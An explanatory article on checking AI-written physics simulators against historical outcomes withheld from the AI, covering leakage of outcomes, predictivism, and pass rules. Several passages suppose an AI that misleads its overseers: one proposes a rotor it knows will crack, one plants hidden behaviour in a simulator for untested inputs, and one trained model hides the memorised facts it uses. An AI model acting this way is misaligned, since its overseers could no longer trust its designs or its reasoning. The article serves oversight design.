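# Testing AI-Designed Procedures and Physical Designs Against Historical Data Withheld from the AI

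## What the test is and what a pass is supposed to show

A held-out historical test checks a predictive model against real events whose outcomes neither the model nor its builders have seen. The testers give the model the starting facts of each past case, withhold the result, and then compare the model's prediction with it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely check their models this way. The test has a more specific use when an artificial intelligence (AI) proposes a machine or procedure and the AI's overseers, the people responsible for it, want to know what would happen before they try the proposal.

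Suppose an AI proposes a new flywheel, a heavy rotor that stores energy by spinning. A rotor that spins too fast bursts, and the fragments can kill. A computer model predicts that the new rotor will hold together up to 30,000 revolutions per minute, twice its operating speed. The overseers want to check the model without risking an accident. They can use the logs of a laboratory that spun 200 older rotors until they burst and never released the bursting speeds of 60 of them. The overseers enter the dimensions, material and temperature of those 60 rotors into the model, record its predicted bursting speeds, and only then look up the measured ones.

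The model in this example is the simulator, meaning any model, built from physical law or learned from data, that predicts the outcome of a design or procedure under given conditions. The 200 rotors are the record, meaning all the real past cases with known outcomes. The 60 are the held-out cases, the part of the record whose outcomes the overseers withhold from the AI and from everyone who builds or tunes the simulator. A baseline is a simple prediction that the simulator has to beat, such as the average bursting speed of past rotors of the same material. The tested range is the span of conditions and kinds of design that the held-out cases cover. If all 60 were steel or aluminium rotors between 20 and 60 centimetres across, spun at room temperature, a carbon-fibre rotor is outside the tested range.

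### Where the proposal comes from

A comment in *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, a June 2022 discussion on the web forum LessWrong that invited unfinished suggestions, proposes a way to test machines designed by AI. It assumes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, might try to mislead the people using it. The AGI writes a physics simulator to check machines that an AI proposes, and the overseers test the simulator on real-world data that the AI cannot access. A companion comment says that a program that predicts the result of a construction procedure should also work for procedures that people carried out in the past and that the AI cannot access.

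The proposed simulator accepts ranges of values as input and returns ranges of results. For example, an engineer would enter a rotor wall thickness of 11.8 to 12.2 millimetres, since no workshop cuts to an exact figure, and would get back a range of bursting speeds. This is meant to separate the predictable parts of a machine's behaviour from the unpredictable parts. The comment makes a fairly modest claim for the scheme as a whole, calling it a "probabilistic safety-measure" that makes it harder for an AI to propose a machine with unexpected behaviour.

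A LessWrong series from the same summer, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, develops the idea further. It considers whether people could start with a superintelligent AGI that does not share their aims and end up with one that does. The first part, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, recommends asking the AGI for a "generator", a narrow program that produces answers, rather than the answers themselves. People can understand a narrow program's code more easily than an AGI, and they can test the program against existing data. One reader replied that such checks are probabilistic, because the AGI may see a flaw that the checkers missed, but that they can still be worth having if people combine many of them in the right way.

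The second part followed in July 2022. *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, a note published with it, adds two demands that matter for testing. The simulator should be general enough for people to try it on many different physical systems, which enlarges the record available for the test. If it cannot rule out that a machine will behave oddly under particular conditions, it should also list the behaviours it cannot rule out. All of this is a sketch, as the thread's title indicates.

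### Simulator, design and honesty

Comparing 60 predicted speeds with 60 measured ones tests the simulator, not the new rotor, which nobody has built or spun. For the new rotor, the overseers have only a prediction from a program with a known score on other rotors. A simulator that passes may well predict that the design will fail, and the overseers want it to catch such failures. Testing the design requires building the rotor and spinning it behind a thick wall. The companion comment in the LessWrong thread recommends that the first trials of AI-designed machinery take place inside an enclosure.

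The held-out test bears on the AI's honesty only where the AI helped write the simulator and a falsehood would show up as a wrong prediction on one of the held-out cases. An AI could, for example, propose a rotor that it knows will crack after a thousand hours of use. Even if the simulator predicted bursting speeds perfectly, the overseers would learn nothing about the cracks, because they never asked about them. An entirely honest AI can also write a bad simulator.

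*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a general audience, describes the kind of research its author wishes were possible for AI, in which researchers test the system, change the development method if the result is bad, and feel fairly reassured if it is good. Car safety research mostly works that way. The author worries that powerful AI systems may appear safer than they are, whereas a car has no way to behave well only during a crash test. Testing a simulator is appealing partly because it turns a question about the AI into a question about a program, which can be much more like a car in this respect, though how much more depends on who wrote the program.

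### Why an unseen outcome counts for more

It is easy to make a model agree with results you already have. A formula with 60 adjustable coefficients can fit 60 known bursting speeds exactly and still be useless for predicting the bursting speed of another rotor. Builders cannot adjust a model to fit a result they do not have, so if the model agrees with that result, the most likely explanation is that it is at least partly right.

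Philosophers of science have argued over how far this reasoning holds since at least the nineteenth century, when William Whewell gave special weight to successful predictions and John Stuart Mill thought they should impress only the ignorant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory accommodates a piece of evidence if its author built it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence otherwise. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicts it than when the theory accommodates it.

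*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives the best-known argument for giving correct predictions more weight than a fit to results already known. One person writes down the results of 100 coin tosses before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Another person watches those 99 tosses, writes down the results, and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Both now have the same list of 100 results, but nearly everyone would trust the first person more about the last toss.

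Suppose for simplicity that a person either has a reliable method or is purely guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, about one in 6 × 10²⁹. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the 99 successes multiply the odds that the predictor has a reliable method by 6 × 10²⁹. Someone who began by giving the predictor one chance in a billion billion of having such a method should end up at about 600 billion to one in favour. The second person would have recited the 99 results correctly with or without a reliable method, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change.

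A simulator should be compared with a baseline, such as the average of past rotors, because the alternative to it is seldom pure guessing. Suppose a good simulator would predict the speed to within 5 per cent of the measured value for nine rotors in ten, and the average would do so for six in ten. Each close prediction then multiplies the odds that the simulator is good, rather than no better than the average, by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Nine close predictions out of ten multiply the odds by only about 10, while 54 out of 60 multiply them by about 790,000. These figures assume that the cases are independent, and twenty rotors cast from one batch of steel would count as far fewer than twenty. They also assume no leakage, meaning that no information about the held-out outcomes reached the AI or the simulator before the test. With enough leakage, a worthless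 simulator scores as well as a good one, and the multiplier falls towards 1.

One objection to using old data is that the 60 rotors burst years ago, so no one can now predict the results. Several philosophers have argued that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He held that a hypothesis draws its weight from prior knowledge together with the data it fits, and that a mere guess gains nothing by having come first. John Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* defends a related position. It denies that the time-order of theory and evidence matters and argues that Maher's account, properly analysed, gives no scientific significance to it either. Marc Lange made the point by changing the coin example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between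 heads and tails. Someone who watched those tosses is then about as credible on the hundredth as someone who called them in advance.

Worrall's positive account applies fairly well to simulators. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are numbers that the core leaves open and that must be set from data. For example, the stress in a thin spinning rim equals the material's density times the square of the rim's speed, and the rim bursts when the stress exceeds the material's strength. The formula is the core, and the strength of a given alloy is a free parameter. If engineers set that strength from some of the rotors in the record, those rotors support the finished model only if the formula has other support. Rotors that were not needed to set the strength also support the formula itself, however old they are. Astronomers knew about Mercury's irregular motion before Einstein's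 theory of relativity accounted for it, but on this view the motion still counted as a success for the theory because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. A historical record can serve as a test for the same reason.

If the only question is whether a model needed the data, overseers can sometimes answer it by inspecting the model instead of withholding data. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compare two imaginary scientists: Penny predicts the second half of a data set from the first half, while Annie sees all the data before she proposes her theory. Annie risks overfitting, which means treating random errors in the data as part of the pattern. One standard score for a model, Akaike's, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. When both theories are known and anyone can compute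 and compare their scores, knowing who saw which data adds nothing. When the theories or the methods behind them are unknown, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. The same is true of a large simulator that an AI has written or trained and that predicts withheld data, because its overseers can't easily tell how much of its good fit came from adjustment. Peter Lipton adds that people who adjust a theory to rescue it are poor judges of how forced the adjustment is.

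A fit to known data still has some value, though some philosophers have denied this. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. After a large number of draws, someone proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data support it very well, because the general model of the draws is secure and leaves only one number to fill in. A simulator built from well-established physics with a single measured constant is much the same, so its fit to the part of the record that was not withheld deserves some credit.

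Philosophers still dispute how often real science resembles the urn and how often it resembles Maher's coin. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, find considerable disagreement about the value of successful prediction. For climate models, which are simulators with a long historical record, Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that predictivism fails, while Mathias Frisch finds a weak form of it at work. Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation even has an advantage, because when a theorist fitted the theory to the data, it is less likely that someone manipulated the data to suit the theory. An overseer should therefore seal the archive of bursting speeds and make it unalterable before the first prediction comes in, so that nobody can later change a measurement that disagrees with a prediction.

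### Four conditions for trusting the design

A good score on 60 old rotors justifies building a new one only if four conditions all hold.

1. The outcomes were really withheld. If the laboratory once printed the bursting speeds in a conference paper and the AI's training text included that paper, the high score may come from memory. The score itself cannot reveal this. Overseers have to establish it from the history of the data.

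2. The score was good enough. The simulator has to beat the baseline, and by a margin that suits the decision. A rotor meant to run at half its predicted bursting speed can tolerate errors of 10 per cent; one meant to run at 95 per cent of it cannot. A single large overestimate may also matter more than a good average, because an overestimate is the error that kills somebody.

3. The record resembles the design. Steel rotors crack, whereas carbon-fibre rotors can fail when their layers peel apart, and 60 successes with the first kind of failure carry little information about the second. Statisticians speak of distribution shift when the cases on which people use a model differ from those on which they tested it.

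4. The simulator does not behave differently outside the record. Resemblance concerns the physical world, but this condition concerns the program, and a program can break it even for a rotor very close to the tested ones. The second part of the LessWrong series gives the example of a calculator with special circuitry for the sum 237 + 418. Tests on other sums would never expose it.

The last of these becomes pressing when the AI that proposes the machine has also written the simulator. Two simulators can give the same results for all 60 held-out rotors but conflicting results for the new one, and the overseers can't use scores on the 60 to decide which simulator to believe. The series suggests checking whether someone can rewrite the simulator's code, without making it longer, so that its answers stay as good where people can check them but change where people can't. If so, that is often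 a reason to trust the simulator less.

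## Choosing the past cases and keeping their outcomes from the AI

Whether the overseers have withheld the outcomes depends largely on where they get the past cases. Restricting access to the results does not withhold them from an AI that was trained on text containing them.

### Four sources of cases

The cheapest method is to split the record by date. For example, the builders may use data on every rotor that the laboratory burst before 2015, while the overseers withhold the data on later ones. A good archive can yield hundreds or thousands of cases. The method works well against builders who have only the older files, but poorly against an AI trained on text from 2025, because that text may include the later results.

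The overseers can instead use only outcomes that came after the AI's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The AI cannot remember these outcomes, provided that the developer states the cutoff correctly and does not update the model afterwards, but it can still find them through a search tool. Collecting enough cases takes time. A laboratory that bursts 20 rotors a year will supply only ten cases in six months, and the overseers have to start collecting again for each new version of the AI. The sample will also lack slow trials, since a two-year fatigue test begun after the cutoff may still be running.

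Companies and laboratories also hold many unpublished results, including failures that journals seldom print. Getting them takes negotiation, a confidentiality agreement and time to clean up old files, and yields perhaps tens or a few hundred cases. Unpublished results can still reach outsiders through conference talks, theses, patents, suppliers' data sheets and, increasingly, files that researchers upload to AI services.

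The outcomes least likely to have reached the AI come from new measurements of old systems. If the laboratory still has unused rotors of old designs in storage, it can burst them now and get results that no existing document contains. Each test destroys a rotor and occupies a protected test pit, so the overseers may be able to test only a dozen cases. The remaining risk is that someone may have published the bursting speed of an identical rotor.

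A sensible compromise is to take most of the cases from a date split and add a few new measurements of the same kinds of rotor. The new measurements are too few to test the simulator thoroughly, but they can show whether the archive cases have leaked.

### Recalling an outcome and deriving it

Suppose an AI predicts that a steel rotor from 2012 burst at 31,400 revolutions per minute, and the measured figure is 31,350. The AI may have recalled the figure from a conference paper, or it may have calculated it from the rotor's dimensions, the strength of the steel and the stress formula. Only the ability to calculate it helps with a new rotor that hasn't been built, because no paper reports that rotor's bursting speed.

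For physical designs, a better rule than a cutoff date is to allow any kind of information that will also be available about the new design. Researchers who test forecasting usually count anything published after the date of the question as a leak, which is too strict here. A 2020 handbook that gives an alloy's strength is a legitimate aid in predicting the failure of a rotor that burst in 1995, because the overseers will have the same handbook when they assess the new rotor. An accident report on the 1995 rotor is a leak, because the overseers will have no such report on the new rotor when they assess it.

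Leakage matters whether the AI makes the predictions itself or writes a program that makes them. A short physics program with five constants can't store 60 bursting speeds, but an AI that remembers the speeds can choose constants that fit them. The measurements below come mostly from language models that answer questions directly. The effect on a short program is probably smaller, but that is a guess.

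### How outcomes get through

Memorised results are the most obvious way for outcomes to reach the AI, and even a faint memory is enough to distort the test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, examine backtesting, which means asking a large language model (LLM) to predict, as of some past date, events whose outcomes people now know. They model a leak as moving the forecast towards the truth. Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information gives a 40 per cent chance to an event that did happen. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, here 0.6², or 0.36, and lower is better. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, if the score without a leak is b and the leak closes a fraction w of the gap, the score falls by b × w(2 − w). The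 same arithmetic holds for the squared error of a predicted bursting speed.

The formula implies that leakage distorts the score most where prediction without the leak is hardest. To test this, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They further trained two copies of an openly available model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text. One copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and the other's included the same documents with the outcomes removed. A single document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This is a problem for the overseers of a rotor test, because a rotor that burst far below its expected speed is among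 their most informative cases and is also the one most likely to have an accident report.

A text can also imply an outcome without stating it. If a manufacturer withdrew a rotor model in 2013, a reader can guess that the 2012 tests went badly. An AI whose training text mentions the withdrawal would have an unfair advantage even if that text never gives the held-out bursting speeds. Most tools for detecting contamination search the training data for the test items themselves, so they largely miss this kind of leak.

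Search tools can also bring in outcomes that were not in the AI's training data. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three language models 827 questions whose outcomes came after all three training cutoffs, so the models could not rely on memory. Without a search tool, leaked material made up between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the reasoning behind the predictions. With a search tool that was supposed to return only pages from before the permitted date, the share was between 16.7 and 18.5 per cent. Date filters can fail because websites often give wrong publication dates and their owners edit old pages. A page from 2011 may contain a correction from 2016 and still carry the 2011 date. It is safer to give the AI a fixed folder of documents that someone has checked than a search engine with a date filter.

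Hindsight can also enter through the description of the case. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, audited tests in which an AI reads about a patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. The descriptions usually come from hospital notes written after the doctors knew the answer. When the AI orders an examination that the patient never had, another program, often given the true diagnosis, makes up a result. Across 27,489 emergency admissions, telling this program the diagnosis changed how much its invented laboratory results revealed by at most 1.4 percentage points, although test builders had worried mostly about this program.

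How the cases were described mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models several accounts of the same 1,053 patients and asked them to choose each diagnosis from 50 categories. The models were right in 25.4 per cent of cases with an account reconstructed mainly from the arrival record, 39.7 per cent with a summary of the kind that test builders use, and 45.3 per cent with the history in the discharge notes. The gap was slightly smaller in another 1,091 patients. It is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail may have come from what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, which the database does not record.

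The AI could similarly infer a rotor test's outcome from the log. An engineer who wrote up the tests afterwards may have mentioned small flaws only for the rotors that failed early, because nobody looked for flaws in the others. The overseers should therefore take the starting facts from documents that predate each test, such as the drawing, the material certificate and the inspection sheet.

Near-duplicates are the easiest leak to overlook. Suppose the 200 rotors in the archive are really 50 designs with four copies of each, and the overseers hold out 60 rotors at random. Each held-out rotor then has a more than 97 per cent chance of having at least one identical copy among the 140 open ones, so a program could score very well just by looking up the nearest match. The overseers should hold out whole designs, and preferably whole batches of metal too, so that no held-out rotor has a near-duplicate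 among the open ones.

### Measuring a leak

The usual check for remembered answers is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but a model can do better on older questions without having remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. Every question resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so none of the models could have remembered an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the forecasts of a human crowd. They did better because a model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

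Estimating how much leakage has improved a model's score requires some outside reference. If a model's average Brier score on older questions is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15, if nothing leaked, to 1. Zhang and Stadie prove that testing the model on more questions of the same kind cannot narrow this range.

One such reference is a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes and whose knowledge ages at the same rate. Suppose the audited model scores 0.12 on older questions and 0.20 on newer ones, while the clean model scores 0.16 and 0.19. Ageing explains 0.03 of the audited model's 0.08 rise, so leakage explains the other 0.05. Adding that 0.05 back gives the audited model a corrected score of 0.17 on the older questions. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, this method overstates the leak. The cutoff can also serve as a reference.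 Knowledge fades gradually, but memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date suggests leakage.

With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the usual check, though the comparisons could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1. They did find a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its documented cutoff of December 2025. I would not rely on the exact size of that jump, because only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and in the experiment with planted leaks the jump was about twice the true average leakage.

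The overseers of the rotor test can check for a leak by comparing the simulator's errors on archive rotors with its errors on newly burst ones. If its typical error is 3 per cent on the archive rotors and 11 per cent on new measurements of similar rotors, the archive has probably leaked.

Zhang and colleagues measure leakage inside the model's written reasoning instead. They split the reasoning into single claims and look up when each claim first became public. They then weight each claim by how much it moved the prediction, averaged over every order in which the claims could be added. Suppose claim A alone improves the prediction by 0.1, claim B alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.8. A adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. B adds 0.5 or 0.7, for an average of 0.6. If only B became public after the permitted date, leakage is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75 per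 cent. An auditor can use these weights to decide which claims to check, but the method cannot detect a memory that the model used without writing it down.

### Trying to make a model ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the AI not to use later information, but this does not withhold the information from it. Zhang and colleagues still measured leakage of 1.0 to 5.2 per cent after such an instruction, on 1,942 questions that the three models might have remembered. Some published tests of AI design rely on little more than such an instruction. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* describes six protein-design contests that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, used to test its research tool. In four of them, the AI was told not to start from existing designs but had access to the contest entries.

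Another common remedy is masking, or removing names and dates so that the AI cannot tell which case it is looking at. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models are good at working out the hidden names from a few contextual details. A rotor's exact diameter, alloy and test temperature could identify it as well as its serial number would, and the overseers cannot mask those details because the simulator needs them. Masking also doesn't remove hindsight from the description. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the diagnosis names from every account, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points throughout, but the gap between the accounts stayed the same. Words such as "melena", a symptom of bleeding in the gut, still pointed to the answer.

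Zhang and colleagues' method, TimeSPEC, checks the model's reasoning as it is produced. One component drafts a prediction with date-filtered search, and another checks the date of each claim. If any claim fails, the system searches again, and the final prediction uses only the claims that passed. On the same 1,942 questions, TimeSPEC reduced leakage to 0.8–1.8 per cent, compared with 4.7–13.1 per cent for search alone, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

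*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to avoid information from after the permitted date. The model writes several answers to each training question. If any answer contains a claim based on later information, the whole group is rewarded only for having fewer such claims. If none do, the reward depends mainly on accuracy. For two Qwen models, the table gives the percentage of claims that cited later information.

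| Task and model | Instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares, Qwen3-30B | 5.4 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Ranking shares, Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Athletes' salaries, Qwen3-30B | 8.1 | 18.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Athletes' salaries, Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-30B | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Court cases, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

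TEMPO's headline result, a fall in leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent, is relative to using the instruction alone. TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six rows, but it needs searches and repeated checks for every question, while a model trained with TEMPO answers in one pass.

These percentages measure only what the models wrote. A model could leave a remembered share price out of its written reasoning and still use it to rank the shares. TEMPO's training may even encourage this, because once the written claims contain no leaked information, the reward goes to answers that match outcomes the model may remember. The trained models scored higher than untrained models did on questions from after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie take this as a sign of genuine prediction, but the two sets of questions were different, and hidden memory could explain the gap equally well.

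A model trained only on text from before a chosen date cannot have learned about anything later, as long as the text is dated correctly. Several groups have built such models. However, each date needs its own model, and a good score for a date-restricted model is weak evidence that a current model would do well. The second drawback matters less here, because the overseers are testing a simulator. They could have a date-restricted model write the simulator, test the finished program on later cases, and use a newer AI only to propose designs. The date-restricted model might well write a worse simulator, but the overseers would see that in the test results.

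### Two disputed discoveries

It can be hard to establish that an AI has not seen unpublished results, even though they look like an ideal source of held-out cases. A dispute from September 2026 shows this difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "autonomously", with only high-level direction from scientists. The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and includes a row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and one copy noticed the repeats. Biologists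 already knew of the enzyme, so the claim of novelty depended on the repeats and a partner protein beside it.

Within a week, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported a challenge from a University of Copenhagen scientist, who said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times story, the scientist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, said that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the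 system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes an email to CNN in which Mestre said he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought it possible that his information had reached the model's training data, but more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's wording suggested. Claude may also have found the pattern independently in public data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

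Outsiders cannot settle the question because they cannot inspect what went into Claude, but a held-out test doesn't require settling it. An overseer who had picked the Copenhagen result for such a test should drop it because the uploaded drafts make it impossible to rule out a leak.

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, on a result they had not yet published. They had found that a family of mobile DNA elements spreads between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. They asked the system how the elements spread, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. In 2025, critics pointed out that the team had already reported that these elements steal viral tails, in a 2023 paper that the system had as input. Penadés accepted that the pieces were in print and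 credited the system with putting them together.

In the co-scientist case, anyone can read the 2023 paper and judge how large a step remained between it and the answer. The system seems to have derived the answer from legitimate knowledge, and the fair baseline is what a biologist would propose after reading the same paper. In the enzyme case, people dispute whether the AI derived the answer at all.

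### Running the test

The following procedure is for the 60 rotors, but little in it is specific to rotors.

1. Appoint a custodian who has no part in building the simulator and no stake in the result. The custodian keeps the bursting speeds on a computer that the AI cannot reach and never pastes them into an AI service, even to tidy a spreadsheet.

2. Write down the rule for choosing cases before anyone looks at the outcomes. Hold out whole designs and batches, and drop any case whose results someone has published or uploaded.

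3. Have someone who does not know the outcomes prepare the case descriptions from documents that predate the tests.

4. Freeze the simulator before the AI or the builders receive the descriptions. The custodian records a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and collects all 60 predictions before releasing anything. Every score that the custodian reports back gives away a little about the outcomes, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

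5. Keep a log of the AI's version and training cutoff, any later training, every prompt, a saved copy of every document it retrieved, every change to the simulator's constants, and everyone who opened the outcome file.

Several checks can then reveal a leak. The custodian can give the AI only a rotor's serial number and test date and ask for the bursting speed. An accurate answer must come from memory or from a pattern in the numbering. The custodian can also put a decoy file containing a few false speeds where an intruder would look first. If a simulator predicts those false speeds, it has had contact with the file. To check whether hindsight influenced the descriptions, someone can remove the dimensions and materials and see whether a simple text classifier still predicts the outcomes from the remaining words.

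Very accurate predictions can also suggest a leak. If identical rotors from one batch burst at speeds that typically differ by 4 per cent, a simulator without access to the outcomes can't consistently predict individual rotors to within 1 per cent. Passing all these checks makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out, which is why the dozen newly burst rotors are worth their cost.

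## Scoring the predictions and limiting the number of attempts

The overseers have to decide whether the simulator has passed by comparing its 60 frozen predictions with the 60 measured bursting speeds. There are many reasonable ways to score the predictions, and a mediocre simulator will look good under some of them, so the overseers should choose the scoring method before the custodian opens the file.

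### What counts as a good prediction

The program should predict the quantity that the decision depends on, which here is the bursting speed. If the overseers asked instead whether each old rotor would have survived at its operating speed, a program that always answered yes would score almost perfectly, because nearly all of them would have. The archive must also have recorded the quantity consistently. If some engineers logged the speed at which the first fragment broke off and others logged the speed at which the motor cut out, an accurate simulator will seem to be wrong about one group of rotors.

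The new design determines the tolerance, the largest acceptable error. The simulator predicts that the new rotor will burst at 30,000 revolutions per minute, and it will run at 15,000. Suppose the laboratory's safety rule requires every rotor to hold together at 1.8 times its operating speed, or 27,000. That is 10 per cent below the predicted burst speed, so the tolerance is 10 per cent of the prediction. The overseers should therefore count a miss whenever a held-out rotor burst at less than 90 per cent of its predicted speed. They measure errors against the predicted speed because they will have only a prediction for the new rotor.

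An underestimate never counts as a miss, because it wastes material but doesn't injure anyone. Under this rule alone, a useless simulator that predicted 5,000 for every rotor would pass. The overseers therefore also need to measure error in both directions and compare it with a baseline.

Suppose the baseline, the average for past rotors of the same material, is off by 4.8 per cent on average and the simulator by 2.9 per cent. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the overseers subtract the simulator's error from the baseline's for each of the 60 rotors. The differences average 1.9 percentage points. If their standard deviation is 4 points, the standard error of that average is 4/√60, or about 0.5. The gap is nearly four times as large, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the engineers would use the stress formula with a handbook value for the alloy's strength when they had no simulator,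 that formula is the better baseline.

No simulator can reduce the average error to zero, because even rotors made to the same design burst at different speeds. If two from one batch typically burst at speeds 4 per cent apart, each rotor's burst speed varies around the batch average with a standard deviation of about 3 per cent (4 divided by the square root of 2). For errors that follow a bell curve, the average error is 0.8 times the standard deviation. Even a perfect simulator would therefore be off by about 2.4 per cent on average, half the baseline's error, and would almost certainly fail a test that required a 60 per cent improvement on the baseline. Requiring all 60 predictions to fall within 5 per cent would be nearly as bad, since a perfect simulator would pass only about once in 400 tests.

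The overseers can also estimate how much of the error comes from the simulator. When errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. An average error of 2.9 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 per cent, and removing the measurement error of 3 per cent leaves √(3.6² − 3²), or about 2 per cent, for the simulator. This calculation misses any fault that all the measurements share. If the laboratory's speed sensor always read 3 per cent high, a simulator tuned on the open rotors would reproduce the fault, match the measurements of the held-out rotors and still overestimate the new rotor.

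### Whether the stated ranges are honest

A simulator that returns ranges should also be checked to see whether it is well calibrated, meaning that its ranges contain the truth as often as claimed. If it gives each of the 60 rotors a range that should contain the bursting speed 90 per cent of the time, about 54 of the ranges should contain the measured speed. Even with correct 90 per cent ranges, the count will vary by chance, falling between 50 and 58 in about 95 per cent of tests. Sixty cases make this a rather weak check, because a simulator whose "90 per cent" ranges contain the truth only 80 per cent of the time would still reach 50 in nearly a third of tests.

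The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 100,000 contains every bursting speed. The interval score is a standard way to reward both properties. For a 90 per cent range, it adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the measured speed falls outside it, and a lower score is better. If a rotor burst at 28,000, a range of 28,500 to 31,500 would score 3,000 + 20 × 500, or 13,000. A range of 20,000 to 40,000 would contain the result but score 20,000. Over many cases, the average score is lowest when 5 per cent of outcomes fall below their ranges and 5 per cent fall above them.

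Predicted ranges can be accurate overall but unreliable for an important group of designs. Suppose 40 of the held-out rotors are steel and 20 are aluminium, and the ranges contain the measured speed for 39 of the steel rotors but only 14 of the aluminium ones. The total of 53 out of 60 looks fine, so the overseers should also check each material separately. They should check the lower ends of the ranges especially carefully, because a rotor that bursts below its range is more dangerous than one that bursts above it.

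### Errors that an average hides

Suppose simulator A has an average error of 2.5 per cent on 58 of the rotors, but predicts 30,000 for two cracked rotors that burst at 18,000, an error of 40 per cent each. Its overall average error is 3.75 per cent. Simulator B has an average error of 4 per cent and never overestimates by more than 9 per cent. Simulator A has the better average, but an engineer who trusted it would sooner or later build a rotor that bursts not far above its operating speed.

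Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight, and here it would put B ahead, but only because two bad errors in 60 are fairly common. A single 40 per cent error among 1,000 rotors would raise the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) from 3 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, and few readers of a test report would notice. The overseers should count large errors separately and find out what happened to each rotor involved.

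### Writing the rule down

A complete pass rule for the 60 rotors might read as follows.

1. No rotor burst at less than 90 per cent of its predicted speed.
2. The simulator's average error is at least 25 per cent lower than the baseline's on the same rotors.
3. At least 50 of the 60 stated ranges contain the measured speed, and their average width is at most 15 per cent of the predicted speed.
4. The custodian may exclude a rotor only for a fault in the test rig that someone has documented without looking at the bursting speed.

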